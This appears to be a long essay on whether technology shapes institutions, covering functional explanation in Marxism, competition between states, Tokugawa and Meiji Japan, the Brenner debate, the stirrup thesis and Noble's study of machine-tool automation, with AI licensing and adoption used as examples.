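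In written comments to graduate students, *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), Levine's co-author Erik Olin Wright explained what such a mechanism must do. A student had mentioned a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. Wright replied that this was a claim about the effects of breakfast. A functional explanation of why children eat breakfast would require showing that doing better at school somehow leads them to eat it.

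Cohen calls an account of this link an elaboration, and describes four kinds.

- In a purposive elaboration, people see the benefit and act to get it. Managers build large factories because they know that scale cuts costs. This does not require competition, since officials at Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, could have enlarged a whole industry for the same reason.
- A Darwinian elaboration needs no such knowledge. Some managers expand for prestige, and others let their firms drift into growth. Smaller rivals have higher costs and go bankrupt, so the average firm gets bigger.
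- The Lamarckian kind takes its name from the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organs adapt as animals use them. People put an old doctrine or practice to a new use, and it gradually changes to suit. Cohen mentions the many political purposes that Christianity has served, helped by small changes of emphasis.
- In a self-deceptive elaboration, the benefit influences people who do not fully admit this to themselves. Cohen thinks this would be fanciful for factories but plausible for ideologies, since members of a ruling class may sincerely believe a doctrine partly because it suits them.

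Each kind of elaboration needs different evidence. To support a purposive elaboration, a historian can look for letters and speeches. Cohen cites Christopher Hill's finding that English nobles and gentry defended the bishops in 1641 because they doubted they could control the state without the church. A Darwinian elaboration requires a record of failures, and it would count against the elaboration if the small firms had survived just as well.

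In the purposive kind, the managers' belief that large factories are cheaper seems to explain why they build them, rather than the real savings, because they would build them even if the belief were wrong. Elster therefore treats explanation by expected effects as a separate type, called intentional explanation. Cohen answers that the facts about cost explain why the managers hold the belief. We can test this by asking whether they would still have believed it if large factories had been no cheaper. If they would have built them regardless, because large factories were in fashion, the functional explanation fails.

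Darwinian explanations are the most appealing kind for whole societies, because rivalry between states might eliminate weaker states as bankruptcy eliminates weaker firms. Elster doubts that analogies with natural selection apply to societies, because social conditions usually change so fast that institutions are still adapting to one set of conditions when the next arrives.

### Who can impose the new institution?

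Marxists usually say that class struggle is the mechanism by which production's needs shape institutions, and Cohen agrees that it brings about the major changes in relations of production. Elster is generally suspicious of functional explanation, but Levine and Wright accept it if someone can plausibly argue that a mechanism exists, even without knowing the details. They object that class struggle does not reliably favour the institutions production needs.

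Levine and Wright distinguish a class's interests from its capacities, meaning the organisation, ideas and material resources it can use in a struggle. A class may have every reason to want new relations of production but no means of imposing them, as they say of the peasants of classical China. Its capacities do not reliably grow with its interest in change, and new technology can weaken the class that Marx expected to transform society. He thought large factories and better communications would bring workers together. Levine and Wright reply that telecommunications and cheap transport also let employers spread production across countries and play one workforce off against another. Managers may also monopolise technical knowledge, leaving workers less able to run production themselves.

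Cohen can reply that being good for production helps a class gain power. Everyone has some stake in a thriving economy, so the class best placed to deliver one attracts allies. A class that cannot run production tends to lack confidence, and if it does seize power, it soon loses it. New relations of production can also spread before any revolution. For example, landlords in a commercial age borrow from merchants. Those who cannot repay lose their land, and others start running their estates on capitalist lines to avoid losing theirs.

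This reply works best for institutions that can grow piecemeal inside an older society. A merchant can lend to one landlord without overthrowing the rest, and each success provides resources for the next. The reply is weaker for socialism as Marx imagined it, where workers must win political power before they can change who controls most of the economy. Levine and Wright had already considered the point about allies and found it insufficient, because people can lose faith in their rulers without being organised to replace them. Cohen later listed their paper among the good criticisms of his work and left two questions open: "What activates the prospective new class? What ensures its victory?"

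Levine and Wright mention one way backwardness can help bring down a ruling class without much pressure from below. A state whose production stagnates may lose a war, and defeat weakens its power to repress a revolution. In China, according to the account they follow, the assault of Western capitalism broke the old ruling class. In these cases the pressure comes from outside the society, so a theory of change through internal class struggle also needs a theory of competition.

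### Licensing as an example

Suppose a country requires every developer of large AI models to hold a licence, and someone says that licensing exists because it lets AI develop safely. This is a functional explanation, and its defender would have to show several things for it to hold.

1. Licensing has the effect. Developers with licences must cause less harm than they would without the system, and AI must still advance. A rule that stopped all development might be safe, but it would not let AI develop safely.
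2. The effect was in prospect beforehand. When legislators passed the law, it must already have been true that licensing would make development safer. If it became useful only ten years later, when inspectors had better tests, that usefulness cannot explain the vote.
3. Licensing tends to appear where it would have this effect and not elsewhere. One country is a single case, so the defender would need comparisons with other countries, or with technologies such as aircraft and medicines.
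4. No common cause accounts for both the licences and the safety. A frightening accident might lead legislators to pass a law and developers to take more care, in which case licensing could accompany safer AI without being there because of it.
5. There is a route from the effect to the law. Officials might have judged the evidence correctly, and would have judged differently had it pointed the other way. Or countries without licensing might have suffered disasters and then copied those that had it.
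6. The people who wanted safe development were able to get the law passed. Public concern may be widespread and still lose to a few well-organised companies.

The explanation would support the shaping claim only if it also showed that AI's properties made licensing a better route to safe development than the alternatives, such as strict liability or public ownership.

A rival explanation is that established companies backed licensing because it kept out new competitors, and that safety was a by-product. Both explanations fit a country in which licensing works. They differ over what would happen if the tests became obsolete and licences no longer made anyone safer. We should expect officials to reform or abolish the system if safety explains it, but the companies to go on defending it if their interests do.

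## Can competition force societies to adopt the institutions a technology favours?

Elster had asked for a mechanism that turns the needs of production into institutions, and class struggle is an unreliable one. Around 1990 some Marxists looked to pressure from other societies. Even if no group within a country can change its institutions, neighbouring countries can conquer it, outsell it or frighten it into reform.

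In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Christopher Bertram (1990) began by observing that classical versions of historical materialism explained each change in a society's form by causes within that society. Marxists knew that techniques and political institutions spread across borders, but this knowledge had played little part in the theory.

In 1993, Alan Carling named the idea competitive primacy and contrasted it with Cohen's version, which he called intentional primacy. Under intentional primacy, people see that new relations of production would make them more productive and act to bring those relations about, a view Carling considered untenable. Under competitive primacy, class struggle produces new arrangements without anyone having to aim at productivity for society as a whole, and selection then determines which of them last. Carling thought this doctrine "may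 even be true".

Carling took his main example from Robert Brenner, a historian of the end of feudalism. Chibber (2011) sets it out in *What Is Living and What Is Dead in the Marxist Theory*. After the Black Death, lords and peasants all over Europe fought over control of the land. Lords east of the Elbe forced their peasants into a new serfdom, while French peasants kept their rights to the land. English lords were too weak to bring serfdom back but strong enough to acquire full ownership of the land, which led to capitalist farming. Carling added that a politically divided Europe would always contain several kinds of feudalism, and that each collapse in population restarted the struggle in all of them. Sooner or later a region of the English type would develop capitalism, and its higher productivity would then give it an advantage over the others in trade and war.

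Chibber thinks this example makes the theory look stronger than it is. Capitalism outproduced every earlier system by an unprecedented margin, so it is easy to believe that capitalist countries would eventually win. Earlier systems were much closer to one another in productivity. Carling admits that a large, clumsy empire with poor technology might still concentrate enough force to defeat a small, more advanced rival. Wars depend on the total resources a ruler can raise, as well as on tactics, ideology and organisation, so they select most directly for military capacity.

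Winning a war also does not by itself change the loser's institutions. The victors would have to rebuild another society's property relations, and Chibber doubts that victorious states had anything close to that ability. Rulers might instead copy a richer neighbour, but they would then have to dismantle the relations on which their own power rests. Carling falls back on a much weaker claim than Cohen's primacy thesis, that competition gives history "a bias weaker than a tendency but considerably stronger than nothing at all".

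In a preview of a later book, which Charles Brown quotes on a mailing list, Carling argues that people cannot deliberately create a social structure. He thinks this rules out most communist-style "social engineering" but leaves room for "social gardening". Brown objects that culture lets each generation learn from the last one's experience without suffering through it again, which works much faster than Darwinian selection. This is a good objection, and Allan Dafoe's 2015 theory allows for it.

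### Selection for strength

Dafoe came to study competition through his work on technology, while looking for how determinists and constructivists could both be right. His theory of competition between societies, military-economic adaptationism, requires the same three conditions as any theory of selection.

1. Societies vary in their technologies and in the institutions through which they use them.
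2. Some combinations make a society richer or more powerful than its rivals, and the rivalry is severe enough for this to affect which combinations survive.
3. Successful combinations persist and spread, through conquest, settlement or copying.

In both Carling's and Dafoe's theories, the pressure comes from outside the society, and people can invent an institution for any reason. Carling's theory needs competition to favour productive relations of production. War selects for military capacity, which is a problem for his theory but a premise of Dafoe's. If a conscript army or a secret police force helps a society win wars, it can spread even where it slows economic growth.

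Dafoe therefore escapes Chibber's best objection, but he gives up the special place that Cohen gave to the productive forces. Competition also selects among technologies, so a society's technology is partly a result of competition and cannot be the starting point for explaining everything else. Dafoe's theory is still determinist in a limited sense, because the available technology determines which institutions would win, and competition forces societies to adopt them.

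If the theory is right, determinism should hold best for whatever matters to wealth and war, and much less well for how a country runs weddings or museums. It should be more visible across continents over centuries than in one ministry over a decade. The theory also implies that harmful arrangements can spread as easily as good ones, and that people have more freedom to choose where rivalry is weak.

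Leaders who see a neighbour lose can change their own institutions before they lose too. Dafoe calls this advance adaptation to an expected threat "vicarious selection". Selection that worked only by destroying the losers would be slow, because states seldom die. In Cohen's terms, vicarious selection is a purposive elaboration backed by a Darwinian threat. It requires leaders who judge the danger correctly and have enough power at home to act on it.

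Vicarious selection also makes the theory easier to abuse, because a defender can describe almost any reform as a response to some threat. Historians should look for evidence that the reformers had the threat in mind, or that reforms came faster when the threat grew.

### How long can a country refuse?

Suppose two neighbouring countries have economies of equal size. One reorganises its ports, hospitals and tax offices so that AI systems can run most of the routine work. The other keeps its existing rules on staffing and liability, because its voters prefer them, and its economy grows more slowly as a result. If the adopter grows at rate *g* and the refuser at rate *r*, the number of years before the adopter is *k* times as large is

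> ln *k* ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ (1 + *r*))

| Adopter's growth per year | Refuser's growth per year | Adopter twice as large after | Ten times as large after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | about 71 years | about 236 years |
| 10% | 2% | about 9 years | about 30 years |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 1,390 years | about 4,610 years |

If the adopter's economy grows only one percentage point a year faster than the refuser's, the refuser can hold out for more than a lifetime. After twenty years the adopter is only about 22 percent larger, a difference that allies, geography or a better army could easily offset. If the adopter grows at 10 percent a year and the refuser at 2 percent, the adopter is more than four times as large after twenty years. A refuser that starts with an economy four times the size of its rival's would keep its lead for about 142 years in the first case and about 18 in the second.

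The bottom row uses invented but plausible figures for the pre-industrial world. The differences in growth there are so small that a lost battle or a bad harvest would matter far more, which supports Chibber's doubt that the case of capitalism can be extended to earlier transitions.

The calculation probably overstates the pressure on a refuser. It assumes that refusal accounts for the whole difference in growth and that the difference lasts, and neither is common. Countries that grew at around 10 percent for decades, as China did after 1978, were mostly catching up with techniques others had already developed. A country that falls behind can also reverse its decision and catch up in the same way. Refusal is most dangerous when the gap opens faster than the country can reverse its decision, or when the leader uses its advantage to stop others from following.

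### Japan

Refusal played a smaller part in Japan's history with military technology than the usual account suggests. Japan is the standard example of a country that refused such a technology until foreigners forced the country to adopt it.

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to make them. Warlords were then fighting for control of the country, so guns spread quickly. Oda Nobunaga's gunners helped defeat the Takeda army at Nagashino in 1575. By 1603 Tokugawa Ieyasu had beaten his main rivals and become shogun, the military ruler. His family held that office until 1867.

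The Tokugawa then ended the competition that had spread the guns. They destroyed their last serious challenger at Osaka in 1615, restricted domain lords to one castle each, and later made them spend alternate years in Edo, now Tokyo. In the 1630s they banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and expelled the Portuguese. Foreign trade continued through a few supervised channels, including a Dutch post at Nagasaki.

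Specialists do not accept the claim in Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan deliberately returned to the sword, proving that a people can turn away from a superior weapon. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), by the historian David Howell, describes a countryside with many guns, which farmers used to keep wild animals off their crops. The authorities regulated who could own and fire guns, and samurai went on studying gunnery. War largely disappeared, and with it the urgent need for better weapons. In 1850 most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which European armies had abandoned long before.

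So Japan's rulers removed the threat from rivals before improvements to the gun, a decisive weapon, slowed for two centuries. Dafoe's theory would predict that sequence, and it does not support Perrin's conclusion about free choice.

The foreign threat to Japan returned when Britain defeated China's Qing empire in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842. That year the shogunate relaxed a standing order to fire on foreign ships. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger squadron and got a treaty. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from the jurisdiction of its courts.

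Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, tried to resist. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a squadron from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal batteries in 1864. Both domains bought modern weapons, allied with each other in 1866 and, in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, overthrew the Tokugawa in the name of the young emperor Meiji.

The new government adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army". It abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription and a national land tax in 1873, and in 1876 ended the samurai's stipends and their right to carry swords. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, a largely conscript army defeated them. Japan later beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

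Japan is an especially good case of vicarious selection, because no foreign power conquered it and imposed these reforms, and the men who carried them out spoke openly about what they feared. But the case also supports Chibber's point about rulers. The shogunate bought ships and hired foreign instructors, yet it could hardly abolish the hereditary order on which its own authority rested. Its opponents were able to abolish that order, and many of them were samurai of modest rank who had less to lose. Foreign pressure led to reform through a civil war, which the shogunate might have won.

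China had met the same navies earlier and suffered more from them. Its government also bought modern arms, but it kept choosing officials through its examination system until 1905, and it fell in 1911–12. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that China lost wars and territory because of the delay. But the delay lasted about sixty years, so the theory would have been little help to someone in 1860 trying to predict how competition would change Chinese institutions within their lifetime.

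### Counting wars and states

A few researchers have tested the role of competition on large datasets. In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Farming communities on a map could acquire institutions that held large groups together, but these took resources to maintain and tended to disappear without outside pressure. Communities fought their neighbours, and winners could pass their institutions on to the losers. War became more intense as chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe, and mountains made conquest harder.

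The researchers compared the simulated map with the places and periods in which large states actually arose. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variation. When they removed the spread of military technology, the figure fell to 16 percent. The drop suggests that military technology accounted for much of the model's fit, and that the model was not simply reproducing geography. But this evidence comes from a simulation, and its builders already knew what the historical map looked like.

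In *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), Turchin and other colleagues used Seshat, a database of past societies that historians and archaeologists helped to code. They tested 17 possible causes of growth in the scale and complexity of societies, in more than 100,000 combinations. The causes represented theories about public goods, class conflict or war. The best-supported combination was rising agricultural productivity and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry.

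Cohen and Dafoe could both claim some support from this result, since farming is a productive force and cavalry is a means of destruction. But "complexity" here covers measures such as population, layers of administration and specialised officials. A kingdom with slaves and a republic of free farmers can score the same on all of them, so the result is evidence about how much government a society has, but hardly any evidence about who controls it.

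For the industrial era, the best test is by Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*. They ask why there are periods when many countries adopt many technologies quickly at the same time. Their answer begins with a formal model of a government choosing how far to support a new technology, on a scale *s* from 0 to 1. Established firms offer it money or votes to block the technology, and consumers offer support for letting it in. The government also has to survive possible conflicts with other states, which the technology makes easier. In equilibrium it picks the *s* that maximises

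> 3*V*(*s*; τ) + *f*(*s*) + *c*(*s*)

*V* is the value of holding one's own against foreign rivals, and it counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all care about it. As support for the technology rises, the firms' benefit, *f*, falls and the consumers' benefit, *c*, rises. The term τ measures how competitive the international system is, and it rises when disputes become more likely or countries become closer in strength. A higher τ makes each extra unit of support worth more in a conflict, so the government supports the technology more and the firms have less reason to oppose it.

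To test this, Milner and Solstad tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured competition by how evenly military, industrial and demographic resources were spread across the world's states. When the concentration of these resources was one standard deviation below average, countries increased their use of new technologies nearly a third faster, by about 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. Changes in concentration also came before changes in adoption, and they found no sign of the reverse. When they excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a confrontation, the relationship became about 20 percent stronger.

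That last check is persuasive, because it is hard to see why a coincidence of trends would depend on the military usefulness of the technologies. But the evidence is weaker than 80,000 observations suggest. Every country in a given year shares the same level of concentration, so the comparison rests on 188 years of one world history, with only a few large swings in concentration.

The study also measures the adoption of technology, whereas the shaping claim is about institutions. One of its examples, railways in Sweden, is relevant here. The Swedish parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and opponents warned, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War began in October 1853, more than a thousand miles away, parliament voted for large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as a minister, compared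 railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

Milner and Solstad quote a historian who judged that public construction of Sweden's railways was not predetermined. An entrepreneur, Count von Rosen, had twice obtained royal permission to build them privately but failed to raise the capital. Foreign danger explains why Sweden wanted railways soon, but von Rosen's failure was an important reason the state became the builder. The state then built the main lines and guaranteed loans to private companies that built others, so public and private ownership lasted side by side even under this pressure.

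### Where the pressure gives out

Competition can eliminate institutions that fail badly and still leave several that work well enough. Cohen's theory ran into the same difficulty, and on Chibber's account technology then only limits the options, while political choices determine which one a society adopts. Meiji Japan's leaders needed revenue and an army under central control, but they did not need a constitution that borrowed heavily from Prussia's. The one they adopted in 1889 did, and it greatly affected the people who lived under it.

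Some states face too little competitive pressure for the theory to predict much about their institutions. Since 1945, conquest has very rarely eliminated a recognised state. South Korea's economy is now dozens of times larger than North Korea's, a much wider gap than any in the first twenty years of the growth table. Yet the North's institutions have survived with help from China and a nuclear arsenal, which makes invasion too dangerous regardless of how good or bad those institutions are.

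Competition within a society can also spread practices that weaken it against other societies. Runciman, in *The Triumph of Capitalism*, argues that selection acts on practices, such as ways of hiring or collecting taxes, and on the roles that carry them, though whole societies may compete too. An official who buys the right to collect taxes and keeps part of the proceeds may prosper and attract imitators while the treasury empties. Only a serious foreign threat gives the ruler a strong reason to end the practice, and by then the tax collectors may be too powerful to remove. Runciman adds that where capitalist practices displace others, nothing implies that the change is irreversible.

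Imitation spreads institutions quickly but not very selectively. Japan's army kept using French instructors for years after Prussia defeated France in 1871, and turned to German advisers only in 1885. The imperial court adopted Western dress for ceremonies in 1872. Reformers cannot easily tell which features of a country made it successful, so they also copy many that did not. Similar institutions in many countries are therefore weak evidence that those institutions were necessary, unless countries that declined to copy them did worse.

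Bagg, in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, is willing to grant that selection acts on every social practice, but argues that this seldom helps explain a particular practice. A practice may spread because its followers have more children, win more wars, attract immigrants or enjoy more prestige, and these pressures often conflict. With so many possible explanations, a scholar can always find some advantage in whatever survived. When the advantage is obvious, as with irrigation or cavalry, historians have usually noticed it already without a Darwinian approach.

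This is a strong objection to a loose statement of Dafoe's theory. The theory is partly protected because it covers only military and economic strength, and Bagg accepts that food supply and coercive capacity are among the few pressures that always operate. But he doubts they always matter much, especially in the modern world. To answer him, a defender would have to say beforehand which institutions make a country stronger, and measure strength by something other than survival. Milner and Solstad do this for technologies, but nobody has yet done it as well for forms of government.

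Bagg draws a practical lesson from the Darwinian view. If a harmful practice brings military advantage, persuading one country to give it up achieves little, because another will eventually try it. People who want to prevent the practice have to change the conditions that reward it. The Tokugawa did so by defeating all their rivals, but most reformers can't do that and shouldn't want to. Countries of similar strength can try a treaty, as five naval powers did in 1922 when they agreed to limit their battleships. The limits held until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

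Milner and Solstad suggest that such restraint is easier when power is concentrated. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, despite their rivalry. Pauses by AI developers likewise become harder to arrange with each additional laboratory that could continue alone.

How well an agreement holds also depends on how much a country gains by breaking it. If cheating raises a country's growth from 2 to 3 percent, its economy will be about 9 percent ahead of the others after nine undetected years. If cheating raises growth to 10 percent, the country will be 16 percent ahead after two years and twice as large after nine. Occasional inspections and some patience could sustain the first agreement, but the second would need inspectors who can detect a violation within months and governments prepared to act on what they find.

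## Have societies with the same technology ended up with the same institutions?

If competition lets several workable institutions survive, some societies with much the same technology should have organised themselves differently for a long time. Historians have argued for decades over whether this happened in late medieval Europe, Carling's main example.

### Europe after the Black Death

The plague of 1347–51 killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. The survivors farmed with much the same ploughs, animals and crops as before, but land was now plentiful and labour scarce. In the economic historian M. M. Postan's model, peasants compete for land when population grows, so lords can demand more rent and labour from them. When population falls, lords compete for tenants and serfdom breaks down. (A serf could not leave without the lord's permission, and the lord could demand payments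 beyond the customary rent.) Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie applied a similar model to the French region of Languedoc in later centuries.

In Postan's model, population drives change, so the model is not technological determinism in the usual sense. But the episode also tests Cohen's primacy thesis, which implies that regions with about the same productive power should have had about the same relations of production.

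Brenner, in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, an article of 1976, compared regions whose populations had followed similar trends.

| Region | After the plague | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| England | Lords tried to hold down wages and movement, and had failed by 1400 | Landlords controlled 70–75 percent of farmland by 1700 and leased it to large tenants who hired labour |
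| France | Most peasants became or remained free and kept hereditary holdings | Small peasant farms, under heavy royal taxes |
| Catalonia | Lords tightened their controls until peasant armies fought them | Free peasants with permanent rights to their land from 1486 |
| East of the Elbe | Lords gradually bound a formerly free peasantry to the land | Estates worked by serfs, exporting grain |

The period before the plague does not fit Postan's model either. Population was growing across Europe in the thirteenth century, and English lords took advantage of this to get more from their unfree tenants, but peasants around Paris, the most crowded part of France, won their freedom in the same century. Trade does not explain the difference either. The districts along the Seine all supplied the Paris market, yet their inhabitants included free peasants, half-free peasants and serfs.

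Brenner explains the difference by the balance of power between classes. A shortage of tenants strengthened peasants' bargaining position, but it also gave lords more reason to tie them to the land, and the result depended on who was better organised. Villages in western Germany had long managed common pastures and shared fields. In the process they had won written charters and fixed rents, and many elected their own magistrates in place of the lord's mayor. East of the Elbe, where lords had directed the settlement of new land, villages were smaller, usually had a single lord and had few commons to defend. Samland, a district of East Prussia, had escaped this kind of colonisation and kept its older peasant communities. In 1525 it became the centre of the only really large peasant revolt in north-eastern Europe, as Brenner's theory would predict.

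English and French peasants were both largely free by 1500, so freedom doesn't explain why only the French kept the land. English lords took over holdings that the plague had emptied. They also charged large fees whenever a holding changed hands, which helped them get rid of customary tenants. Peasants rebelled over these fees, most seriously in 1549, and lost. The French crown taxed peasants directly, so it had an interest in protecting their holdings from the lords.

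One small English case is especially hard for Cohen to explain. By the early fourteenth century, some English farmers knew of convertible husbandry, which raised output by alternating fields between crops and grass. Battle Abbey adopted it on its manor of Marley, which it farmed entirely with wage labour. The abbey had first tried to force its free tenants there into serfdom so that it could charge them more. When that failed, it bought them out and had to find another way to make the land profitable. Most English lords could demand more from their serfs instead, and they ignored the method. Property relations therefore determined who had a reason to use it.

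According to Understanding Society's *The Brenner debate revisited* (2010), the argument that followed was one of the defining controversies in economic history. Postan and John Hatcher replied that they had never ignored class, and that lords used their power within limits set by population and land. Heide Wunder, a historian of Germany, argued that eastern villages had communal institutions too. Patricia Croot and David Parker thought that small English farmers had made many of the improvements Brenner credited to large tenants. The economic historian Robert Allen later supported this with evidence from the south Midlands, where small farmers achieved much of the seventeenth-century rise in yields.

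Other Marxists objected that Brenner had separated class struggle from production. Davidson (2013), in *Is there anything to defend in Political Marxism?*, argues that Marx treated the productive forces as primary and saw capitalism emerging in several parts of Europe, so Marx needed no special mechanism to explain England. But Davidson also calls the growth of productive forces "an enabling condition" that makes certain societies possible but not inevitable, which a contingency theorist could accept.

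These replies weaken Brenner's explanation more than his comparison. If Wunder is right, village organisation cannot explain the new serfdom, at least not by itself. Brenner also admits that he cannot adequately account for the different strengths of lords across Europe. Without an independent measure of strength, we could easily infer that lords were stronger just because they won. Still, the regions did diverge, and neither Postan's model nor Cohen's theory explains why.

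Cohen could use Carling's argument about competition to reply that the divergence was temporary, because England industrialised first and then put pressure on other countries. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon crushed its army. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after losing the Crimean War to an alliance that included Britain and France.

This reply is reasonable for serfdom, although the change took about three centuries and the army that beat Prussia came from a country of small peasant farms. It works much less well for everything else in the table. By around 1900, England, France and Prussia all had railways and chemical fertiliser, but large tenant farms still dominated England, France still had millions of peasant owners, and Prussian nobles still ran great estates, now with hired workers.

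### The stirrup and the knight

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup led to feudalism, by which he meant a society dominated by warriors who held land in return for fighting on horseback. His argument has four steps.

1. The stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century.
2. A rider braced in stirrups could clamp a lance under one arm and strike with the full weight of the horse.
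3. Charles Martel, the Frankish ruler, saw the advantage and wanted an army of such riders. But horses, armour and years of training cost far more than an ordinary farmer could afford.
4. Martel therefore seized church land and granted it to men who agreed to serve as cavalry.

A 1965 review of the book in International Socialism traced further effects. Heavier blows called for heavier armour, which stimulated ironworking, and better armour led to the powerful crossbow. White summed up the effect in a widely repeated line: "Antiquity imagined the Centaur; the early Middle Ages made him the master of Europe." *The Great Stirrup Controversy* quotes the passage and judges it fundamentally untrue.

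Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in a 1963 review for *Past and Present* titled "Technical Determinism". Sawyer dealt with the stirrup and Hilton with a later chapter on the plough. They argued that White had built a long chain of deductions on very little evidence. There is hardly any sign that Frankish riders commonly used stirrups in Martel's time, or charged with the lance clamped under the arm. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries later, still shows many Norman horsemen throwing their spears or stabbing overarm. Bernard Bachrach added in 1970 that Martel's campaigns depended heavily on foot soldiers and sieges. White kept defending his argument, but few specialists now accept it.

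Comparing societies weakens White's argument just as much. Chinese riders had stirrups by the fourth century. The Avars, a people from the steppe, brought them to central Europe in the sixth, and Byzantine cavalry soon adopted them. None of these societies developed the institutions that White attributed to the stirrup. White himself pointed out that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and still fought on foot at Hastings in 1066.

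Lynn White wrote that a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter." That makes him a softer determinist than Sawyer and Hilton's title suggests. But if the Franks changed their institutions after getting the stirrup and other societies that had it didn't, the stirrup can't explain the difference, and we need to know what else was different about the Franks.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Heavy cavalry is expensive everywhere, and a ruler with little cash has to support it somehow. One way is to grant land. The Ottoman sultans instead often gave a cavalryman the right to collect revenue from certain villages, which they could take back and which his sons did not automatically inherit. Both arrangements paid for horsemen, but only land grants readily produce a hereditary aristocracy, the part of feudalism White most wanted to explain.

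Historians have since questioned the standard account of feudalism as well as the stirrup's role in causing it. Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that the textbook picture of lords granting fiefs to vassals owes a good deal to lawyers of the twelfth century and later. White's book is still considered a founding work of its field, and *Determined disjunction* (2019) traces its popularity over half a century. But the episode is weak evidence for or against the claim that technology shapes institutions. If the Franks of the 730s hardly used the stirrup, its effects there cannot show what a widely used technology does to institutions.

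### Who programs the machine?

In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) studied the automation of machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. The case was recent enough for him to interview the engineers. Until the 1940s, a skilled machinist guided most of these cuts by hand. Factories made many parts in small batches, so an automatic machine had to switch easily from one part to another. Engineers found two ways of giving such a machine instructions.

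General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and with them the machinist's skill. The machine then played back the tape to make copies. Numerical control, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated in 1952, was designed to do without that skill. A programmer described the part mathematically from a drawing and converted the description into coded instructions for the cutting tool.

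After numerical control won, small firms found it too expensive, and planning moved from the shop floor to the office. Noble thought it strengthened large firms and their managers because large firms and the US Air Force had backed the design that suited them. A determinist would say instead that these changes were natural effects of the technology.

Noble had good evidence about the Air Force, which spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Early on, only one machine-tool builder was interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 the Air Force switched an order for other machines to numerically controlled ones, and it paid to install and maintain more than a hundred of them in its suppliers' factories. It also promoted a programming language, APT, which needed large computers and mathematically trained staff. Noble argues that for a decade this held back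 simpler languages that small shops could have used.

The evidence about managers' motives is more anecdotal. General Electric began its automation project soon after the biggest strike in its history, which machinists had led. Engineers who worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speed and output with the machinist. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do."

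Another explanation is that numerical control was chosen over record-playback for its cost and precision, and Noble concedes part of this. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curves, which required the machine to control four or five directions of movement at once. Record-playback could not make them. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and clamps that guided older machines. On simpler parts, however, both systems could work to a thousandth of an inch, so precision was not a reason to choose one over the other.

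Noble says that he emphasises control because other accounts usually leave it out. That is a fair reason to write about control, but it doesn't show how much control mattered. His later book on the subject, *Forces of Production* (1984), drew the same complaint. According to an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, *David F. Noble* (2011), the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired the book but thought it disregarded economic explanations of innovation, and the labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic.

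A toolmaker named B. Kuttner made the economic case in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, writing that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it was practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that it worked only under an experienced machinist. He estimated that such workshops had about 90 percent of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book there, replied with an industry survey that refutes this figure, since plants with more than a hundred workers had 60 percent of the numerically controlled machines. But the same plants had 60 percent of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Any effect the early subsidies had on small firms had largely disappeared by then.

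Managers sometimes accept higher costs to gain control over workers. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, retells how Cyrus McCormick II installed new moulding machines at a Chicago factory in the 1880s. Unskilled workers could run them, but the castings were worse and cost more. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time they had helped him destroy the moulders' union.

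The two explanations of Noble's case probably apply to different parts of the industry. Aircraft makers needed numerical control for their most complex parts and would have wanted it even if their machinists had always followed orders. Small shops making simple parts could have used record-playback, but no company ever seriously tried to sell it to them. Subsidies and the preferences of large customers explain this better than any technical flaw in record-playback.

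Once the machines were installed, managers got much less control than they had hoped. Tools wore down and programs contained errors, so a skilled worker had to stand by and correct the cut. Operators could also turn a dial to slow the machine, and in many shops Noble found the dials set at 70 or 80 percent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent.

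Noble's best comparison is between two factories that made similar products with the same types of computer-controlled machine. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs, and managers often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited the programs themselves and sometimes rewrote them completely. One Norwegian programmer did not mind, because "the operator knows best".

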